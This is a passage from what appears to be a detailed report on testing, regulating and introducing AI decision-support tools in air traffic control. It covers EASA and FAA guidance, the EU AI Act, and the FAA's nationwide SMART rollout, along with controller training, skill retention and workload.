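| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |

A 200-hour trial would be a big undertaking, but even with no loss of separation it could not rule out a rate of 0.015 losses an hour, or about one every four days in a sector open 16 hours a day. A pair of controllers simulating six hours of traffic a day would need 5,000 days to reach the last row. The formula also assumes that the hours resemble real traffic and differ from one another, so replaying one easy exercise 200 times would be much weaker evidence.

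The first row helps explain why instructors' judgement is so useful. An assessor can learn almost nothing about the rate of separation losses from ninety minutes without one, but can identify a faulty method from six clearances that failed to ensure separation.

Researchers can do something similar in a team trial by counting events that are more common than losses of separation, such as conflicts that controllers resolve with less than two minutes left. If there are 40 of these in 200 hours with the present tools and 20 in 200 hours with the new one, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. A difference between two losses of separation and one could easily be chance. However, a new tool can reduce the common events while adding a rare kind of failure, such as dropping an aircraft from its calculations, so the count is only part of the evidence needed for a safety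 argument.

Developers can quickly run the tool alone through 30,000 hours of traffic if they have enough computers. They can also add simulated controllers, but then the result depends on how often they assume a controller notices an error, and the team trial has to measure that rate.

### From simulation to live traffic

In the third stage, often called shadow mode, the tool receives live data but the controllers on duty do not see its advice. This exposes the tool to late flight plans, missing radar returns and clearances that somebody forgot to enter. The centre can count how often the advice changes before a controller would have used it.

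Judging whether the advice was good is harder, since nobody follows it. If the tool recommends a descent and the controller turns the aircraft instead, the descent might have worked just as well. Researchers can simulate what would have happened, but they should use a different flight-path predictor from the tool's, or the simulation may repeat the tool's mistakes. Off-duty controllers can also review a sample of solutions without knowing which came from the tool and which from a colleague.

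Limited use is the first stage at which an error can affect passengers. The centre should keep its normal staffing and capacity, and decide in advance what would make it switch the tool off. The FAA has chosen limited use for SMART, whose advice carries less risk because it concerns schedules rather than separation.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels, from 0 to 3, by how it shares work with people (EASA, 2026). *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) explains how the agency divides the upper three. The examples below are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

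| Level | What the machine does | Example in a control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting old traffic records |
| 1A | Supports people with information | Conflict detection with a learned flight-path predictor |
| 1B | Helps people decide | A ranked list of solutions |
| 2A | Carries out tasks that a person asks for | Sending a clearance once the controller approves it |
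| 2B | Takes the initiative and negotiates with people | Sharing flights with a controller |
| 3A | Runs the operation while a person supervises and can intervene | Controlling all night traffic under supervision |
| 3B | Runs the operation without anyone able to intervene | None today |

Kirwan puts the most important boundary between levels 2A and 2B, where the machine starts to act on its own initiative. That is a reasonable place to look for new kinds of failure, but a tool's level does not measure its risk. If a busy controller accepts a tool's recommended descents without reading them, the tool is in practice making the decisions, even though it is classified as level 1B.

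EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the output. It says a tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. It would be hard for a supplier to argue that controllers do this, because in the trials described earlier, controllers accepted more advice when they were busy and students missed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

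EASA's AI rules are still unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a further proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. When EASA described its work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed only the first proposal and a June draft of the third edition of its guidance. EASA intends to use the rulemaking to change the regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment. Until those changes are made, a centre has to obtain approval under existing aviation law, but it can use the drafts to anticipate the new requirements.

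EASA suggests that authorities begin by asking applicants what the tool is for, what it must not be used for, and which decisions it may influence. They should also ask:

- whether the tests covered abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones
- where the training data came from and whether they represent the traffic
- whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong
- who remains responsible when automation is advanced
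- how the organisation will notice if performance declines after the tool enters service

The question about the human role matters most when a tool depends on controllers to catch its errors. EASA writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An applicant could answer the question with team trial results and measured takeover times, but saying that the controller can always override the tool would not answer it.

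### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic control

The EU AI Act does not appear to apply its high-risk requirements directly to ordinary air traffic control tools. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, but in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that annex lists the EU's main aviation regulation only where it concerns unmanned aircraft.

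A system can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes as covering digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. The page does not mention air traffic.

The Act affects control centres indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this duty to further parts of aviation law, including those on air traffic controllers. The duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not the centres.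 Centres will have to meet the requirements only once they are in aviation rules, and in the form those rules set out. The Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, in December 2027 and August 2028, therefore do not apply to a conflict detection tool.

The July regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, and so affects which tools the future aviation rules must cover. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. Conflict detection clearly qualifies. The supplier of a tool that suggests direct routes to save fuel should not assume that the tool is exempt, because a wrong suggestion could send an aircraft into another's path.

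Some of the Act's general duties probably already apply to centres. For example, an organisation that uses AI must take measures to help its staff understand it. The new provisions for testing high-risk products in real conditions are less likely to help, because for aviation they seem to cover only unmanned aircraft. None of this EU law binds NATS, which answers to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

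The July regulation lists generative AI among the technologies that approved bodies may assess in high-risk systems, so the Act regulates such systems rather than banning them. Kirwan's claim that the Act rules out generative AI, such as large language models, for safety-critical systems therefore goes too far. The listing does not settle whether a language model could ever meet the requirements for separating aircraft.

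### What the FAA has published

The United States has no equivalent law, and the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, deals with AI in aircraft. It mentions that AI might make air traffic management safer, but does not cover using AI to make airspace more efficient. It therefore does not provide a way to approve a controller's tool, although several of its principles would suit such a tool.

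The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system needs its own safety assurance. The FAA gave research on learning systems a lower priority and expected it to take more than three years, so a tool that retrained itself every night would have no approval method under the roadmap.

The FAA also says that ordinary software checks are not enough for a neural network, because engineers can't trace the thousands of numbers inside it back to requirements, as they normally do with each part of a program. They have to rely more on testing and on limiting what the network can do. An industry committee formed in 2019 is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. By August 2025, it had published a statement of concerns and a set of definitions, but not yet the standard, according to SAE International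 and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

Another principle is to treat AI as a computer, not a colleague. The FAA argues that describing AI as a human-like assistant blurs who is responsible, and that responsibility moves to the designer when automation takes over people's work. Some European projects instead use the terms "teaming" and "digital colleagues". The difference is partly vocabulary, but the FAA's wording makes it harder to hold a controller responsible for flights that a machine directs.

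*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to controllers' tools. It covers software that raises alerts, helps to diagnose faults or recommends plans in air traffic control, flow management and maintenance. It is for the specialists, developers and managers who design and buy FAA systems. The Transportation Research Board's public record of the project, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, shows that the FAA's human factors division had sponsored the work since December 2022, more than a year and a half before the roadmap came out, so the guidance did not grow out of the roadmap. The guidance can improve what the FAA asks suppliers to build, but it is advice, not a certification rule.

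### 165 requirements and what they prove

Kirwan has turned decades of research on people and automation into a list of 165 requirements that designers can work through. The requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to whether the organisation is ready for the tool. The list goes further than a regulator's would by including staff skills and well-being. Kirwan argues for acting early because electronic cockpit displays at first led to a series of accidents involving automation, and waiting for similar experience with AI would mean learning from accidents again.

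Design teams tried the requirements on three prototypes from HAIKU, a European research project. One directs a pilot's attention to the right instruments after a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. Another helps a crew choose a new destination when weather closes the planned one. The third does repetitive tasks for a controller in a remote tower and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

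Kirwan reports that the list suited prototypes at different stages and levels of autonomy, and that the teams found the approach acceptable. This is encouraging evidence that people can use the list, but it doesn't show that tools which satisfy it are safer. Testing the list's effect on safety would require comparing tools designed with and without it. Also, none of the prototypes was for en-route control.

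A more general objection to such lists is that they can record human oversight without proving it. A centre can tick "the controller can reject the advice" because the screen has a button for it, even if nobody has time to press it. A total score makes this worse, because a tool that meets 160 of 165 requirements scores 97% even if one of the missing five is the controller's ability to take over in time.

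The objection is strong against using a list as the main evidence for approval, but weaker against using one during design, when a forgotten requirement is still easy to add. A trial cannot catch forgotten requirements, because it tests only the situations that somebody thought to include. EASA also warns against treating its themes as separate checklists. The remedy is to pair each important requirement with a test that the tool could fail.

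| Typical requirement | What a record would show | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can reject advice | A button and a training certificate | The share of planted errors that controllers reject at peak times |
| The controller understands the tool's limits | A page in the manual | Whether controllers can predict which cases it will get wrong |
| The controller can take over | A written procedure | Whether the slowest takeovers finish in the time available |

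An approval should state the conditions in which the tool passed, including the software version, the sector, the amount of traffic and the number of controllers. If two controllers caught the errors in the trial, the results do not support using the tool with only one controller.

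## Bringing the tool into daily use

The conditions written into an approval start to change once controllers use the tool every day. Traffic grows, experienced staff retire, and people form habits that trials were too short to reveal. The FAA's SMART platform expanded from three airports to the whole United States in seven weeks. It plans traffic and does not separate aircraft, so it is an easier case than a tool for executive controllers. Even so, its introduction has led to disputes over evaluation, training and whom the agency consulted.

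### Who can refuse SMART's advice

SMART predicts where and when flights will exceed the airspace's capacity. Its roughly 200 data streams include weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Phillip Buckendorf, head of the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, also lists winds, turbulence and runway closures in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* The company had already built a similar tool for airline dispatchers. SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

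Suppose SMART predicts at 10:00 that storms will close one of two arrival routes at 15:00. The sector on the other route would then receive 50 flights in an hour but can take only 40. The remedy might be to send ten of them through a sector further north.

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how such a recommendation reaches local facilities. Specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send the recommendation to the FAA's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it.

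Three offices therefore review each recommendation, but they all start from the same forecast, so they may miss the same errors. If each office independently caught half of the bad recommendations, one in eight of them would get through. But if an out-of-date staffing figure misled the first two offices, the local manager might be the only one who knows that the northern sector is a controller short. The local manager's review is probably the most valuable check, and the manager needs enough time to do it.

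Executive controllers get no advice from SMART. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres. The northern sector's executive controller receives ten more aircraft, some on a route they do not usually fly. The controller can turn or climb the aircraft to keep them apart, but cannot refuse them the way he or she could refuse a recommended heading.

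Bedford also said that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes before they file their flight plans. A route chosen this way would presumably look like any other when it reached the centre, so the centre would need a way to identify these flights to learn how the tool affects a sector's traffic.

### From three airports to 22 centres

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
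| June | The FAA awards Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth about $875 million |
| 21 September | Limited use begins around Washington's three main airports, with a 90-day evaluation planned |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause SMART |
| 13 October | House Democrats ask the Government Accountability Office to audit it |
| 10 November | The FAA announces its extension to all 22 en-route centres |
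| 13 November | A telecommunications failure leads to a nationwide ground stop |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask what data justified the extension |
| 1 December | Bedford tells a House subcommittee that the FAA is still validating SMART |

The extension came 50 days into the planned 90. Bedford said airlines and others in aviation had asked to test the tool on routes outside the capital region. Those requests are a fair reason to widen a test, but they do not show that the test had succeeded. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none and said that the FAA had put a safety officer on the project.

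Extending the tool everywhere at once also removed the best comparison. The FAA could have picked 11 of the 22 centres at random, introduced SMART there first, and compared their delays and workload with those at the other 11 for several months. Now it can compare each centre only with its own past, when the weather, traffic and staffing were different. The 90 days end on 20 December, so the evaluation will not include a summer thunderstorm season, when a tool for routing flights around storms should matter most.

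### What the figures leave out

The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and the November announcement, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). That comes to 30 hours of flying time saved over 50 days, from three or four flights a day. This is a promising start, but a small sample on which to base a national system.

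Any estimate of the time saved by rerouting depends on a prediction, because nobody can observe how long a flight would have taken on its original route. An average saving of 10 minutes can also include flights that lost time, for example if 150 flights each saved 14 minutes and 30 each lost 10. The average covers only the rerouted flights, so it leaves out any delay they caused to others.

The largest gap is controller workload. Suppose the ten flights in the earlier example each save 10 minutes, but bring three crossing conflicts and four climbs or descents into the northern sector. The flights would add 700 seconds of work there, or 19% of an hour, by the short formula that Flynn and colleagues tested. A sector at 50% workload would rise to 69%, just within the European limit, while one at 55% would exceed it. The FAA's figures would show 100 minutes saved in either case. The sector that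 loses the flights would have less work, so the reroute may still be worthwhile.

Bedford gave Congress the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could check this by running SMART on the data available that morning. It should also test days when a forecast storm never arrived, because a tool that always predicts severe weather would have predicted this storm too.

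### What the two sides disagree about

The FAA and its supplier emphasise that humans make the decisions. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says that humans will always manage American airspace, and Buckendorf says that "the machine never makes a decision". The path through Warrenton and the tool's separation from controllers' systems support these statements.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so cannot judge its effect on the workforce, according to a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. NATCA represents traffic management coordinators and specialists as well as controllers, according to a June press release from the Aviation Innovation Coalition, an industry group that the union had just joined. So even if SMART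 is for traffic managers rather than controllers, the FAA did without the union of some of the people most likely to handle the tool's advice, though others may have tested it.

In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked how the FAA tested SMART in severe weather and with degraded data, what training staff received, and what would count as success. They had heard from several sources that frontline staff got a few days' notice of the launch or none. They also asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI, for which federal policy requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training.

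The FAA's November announcement did not answer these questions. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, the second letter said that Congress had still received no substantive proof of validation. It also cited unproven reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Private talks seem to have been more reassuring. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that Representative Don Beyer, who had called for SMART's suspension on its first day, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries.

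Much of what the two sides say is compatible, since people can have the final say over a tool and still lack the training to use it well. The lawmakers overstate the danger when they describe SMART as making life-or-death decisions, because an unnecessary reroute mostly wastes time and fuel. But a recommendation that sends too many aircraft to one sector affects safety, since the executive controller then has less time for each. Duffy's claim that SMART will reduce stress on controllers is the one that most needs evidence, and the flight times and fuel figures provide none.

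### The November ground stop

Three days after the extension, the FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, with about 3,500 aircraft in the air. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and controllers used them to bring the aircraft down safely.

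Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* reports that Duffy denied that same day that SMART was the cause. Bedford gave a fuller account on 1 December, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Bedford said a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had failed to install a router in Arkansas on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, and forced the change through, which flooded the network with signals from a backup copper line. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent line upgrade made worse.

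Neither account involves SMART, and the trouble in Arkansas began while the tool was still limited to the Washington area. The explanation is convincing, although the agency and the contractor that gave it both have reason to defend themselves. On 2 December, Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

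### Involving controllers while the tool can still change

A centre introducing a tool should involve controllers before the supplier fixes the tool's rules. CODA's developers learned in a workshop that five seconds was too little time to object, while the limit was still easy to change. Changing it after installation would have required new software, tests and training.

For a tool like SMART, the group should include traffic managers as well as planning and executive controllers from the sectors that would receive rerouted flights. They can supply facts that may be missing from the data, such as that a sector becomes difficult with only 25 flights when a military area is active. The group should have people from every watch and some who dislike the idea. Its members also need to see what happened to each objection, because controllers who give advice and never hear back have little reason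 to offer more.

If twelve controllers each spend five days on the project, the centre has to cover 60 shifts, which is hard when people already work six-day weeks. A centre that cannot cover those shifts should delay the tool, since training everyone will take even more.

### Training on the tool's mistakes

A demonstration teaches traffic managers how to operate the tool, but they also need to practise catching its mistakes before the launch. A trainer could show them 30 recorded situations, ten of them with bad advice, and ask them to accept or reject each recommendation and say which data is wrong in those they reject. In one case, the tool might rely on yesterday's staffing figures. In another, it might send flights to a sector that looks quiet by flight count but has many climbing aircraft.

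Executive controllers who receive only the resulting traffic need a shorter course. It should explain why flights will arrive on unfamiliar routes, how long the arrangement will last and whom to tell if the sector is filling up. Otherwise a controller trying to help may give a rerouted aircraft a direct route back into the congestion it was avoiding.

### Fourteen hours a month

A controller who seldom solves a conflict unaided will gradually get worse at it. One safeguard is the UK rule that controllers must work 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield cite this rule when they warn of skill loss among controllers who only supervise software. They suggest rotating roles, keeping some hands-on control, and training people in the software's methods and limits. These proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them.

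Only time spent controlling counts towards the 14 hours. Procter and Rouncefield do not say whether supervising a machine that controls the sector would qualify, and the answer could decide how much protection the rule gives. If a controller shared the work with a machine as the Maastricht controllers did, a logbook could record 14 hours at the screen that included only about three hours of manual work measured by flight time (23%), or seven measured by clearances (51%).

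A centre should count manual work separately from time at the screen. A monthly minimum of conflicts solved without advice, some of them in busy traffic, would protect the skill more directly than counting hours. A controller who handles ten conflicts an hour would solve 140 by hand in 14 hours, but only 14 if the tool solved nine out of ten. Those 14 may be good practice if the tool solves all the easy conflicts, but they may be nearly worthless if it solves the hard ones.

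To detect a slow decline, the centre needs to record how well its controllers work in simulator sessions before it installs the tool. It can then repeat the same kind of session every year with the tool switched off. A falling average would show that the manual minimum is too low. Trainees who arrive later need a separate comparison, because they may never have learned to work unaided.

Traffic managers can lose skills too. After following SMART's forecasts for two years, a manager may find it hard to judge from a weather map how many flights a sector will be able to take. Traffic managers could have a rule similar to the UK's rule for controllers, such as planning one shift a month by hand and then comparing the plan with the tool's.

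### Rehearsing the loss of the tool

On the day SMART launched, a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. This and the November failure were two serious losses of communications in eight weeks. SMART depends on 200 data streams, so it will sometimes have to run without some of them.

A complete failure is obvious, but the rehearsal should still settle who announces it, which reroutes stay in force and how much traffic the centre will accept until the tool returns. If SMART stops at noon, after local managers have approved reroutes for the next four hours, cancelling them all could send dozens of flights back towards a storm. Keeping them all would mean following a forecast that nobody is updating. A sensible rule would be to keep the reroutes that begin within the hour and have traffic managers review the rest by hand.

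A partial failure is harder to notice than a complete one. If the staffing data stop at 06:00 but the display stays normal, SMART could go on planning for five open sectors after one has closed for lack of staff. Some rehearsals should freeze one data stream without warning, to measure how long people take to notice. The display should show the age of the latest data in each important stream, and the centre should set an age limit beyond which nobody acts on the advice.

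### Logging what people refuse

The lawmakers asked whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override. Every centre should record this, and the log should cover every stage of review. Suppose SMART makes 100 recommendations. The specialists in Washington drop 20, the Command Center drops 10 of the remaining 80, and local managers reject 14 of the 70 that reach them. A log kept only at the facilities would give a refusal rate of 20%, although people refused 44% of the original recommendations.

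Each log entry should record the advice, the software version, the time, the decision and a reason from a short list, such as weather, staffing, workload or a data error. The centre should later add the outcome. If staffing is the reason for most refusals at one facility, the staffing data are probably wrong. If refusals fall from 20% to 2% within a few months, the tool may have improved, or people may have stopped checking its advice. The centre can find out which by reviewing a random sample of accepted advice. It should do this anyway, because reviewing only refusals would miss bad advice that everyone accepted.

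Controllers will record their real reasons for rejecting the tool's advice only if they aren't penalized for rejecting it. If managers use the log to rank controllers by how often they comply, refusals will disappear from the log, whether the advice is good or bad.

### Where the saved time goes

When a tool saves controllers time, a centre can leave that time with them, accept more traffic or employ fewer people. Suppose twenty controllers run ten sectors, and a tool cuts each controller's work in a busy hour from 40 minutes to 35. The table assumes that work grows in proportion to traffic and that the remaining controllers share the work equally.

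| Use of the saving | Work per controller in the busy hour |
|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 min (67%) |
| Controllers keep the time | 35 min (58%) |
| Centre accepts 14% more flights | 40 min (67%) |
| Centre closes one sector and runs the rest with 18 controllers | 39 min (65%) |
| Centre does both | 44 min (74%) |

Raising capacity or cutting the roster uses up most or all of the saving. Doing both leaves controllers busier than before the tool arrived and pushes them over the 70% limit. This can happen unintentionally if different departments make the two changes, each relying on the same five minutes saved. The result would be worse in practice, because conflicts grow faster than traffic.

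The centre could detect such a change from certain records. It should start keeping them a year before the launch, so that it can compare the same months before and after.

| Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Declared capacity of each sector | It rises soon after the launch |
| Flights per controller-hour at the screen | They rise while workload ratings stay level or increase |
| Hours that each sector stays open separately | They fall at the same level of traffic |
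| Time that one person does both jobs, or that one planning controller serves two executive controllers | It increases |
| Staffing target and overtime | The target falls but overtime does not |
| Occupancy in the busiest 15 minutes | It is no lower than before the tool |

Fox Business' *FAA: Shutdown-driven staffing shortages disrupting operations at major airports* reports that Duffy said in October 2025, during a government shutdown, that staffing normally caused about 5% of flight delays but had caused 53% in recent days. Because SMART's data include staffing, traffic managers can use it to steer flights around a sector that is short of controllers. That protects the people on duty and may prevent a delay, but it also makes the shortage harder to see, since the flights arrive on time by a longer route and nobody records a staffing delay. If staffing delays fall after such a tool arrives,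 the centre should check whether it has more controllers or is only routing traffic around short-staffed sectors.
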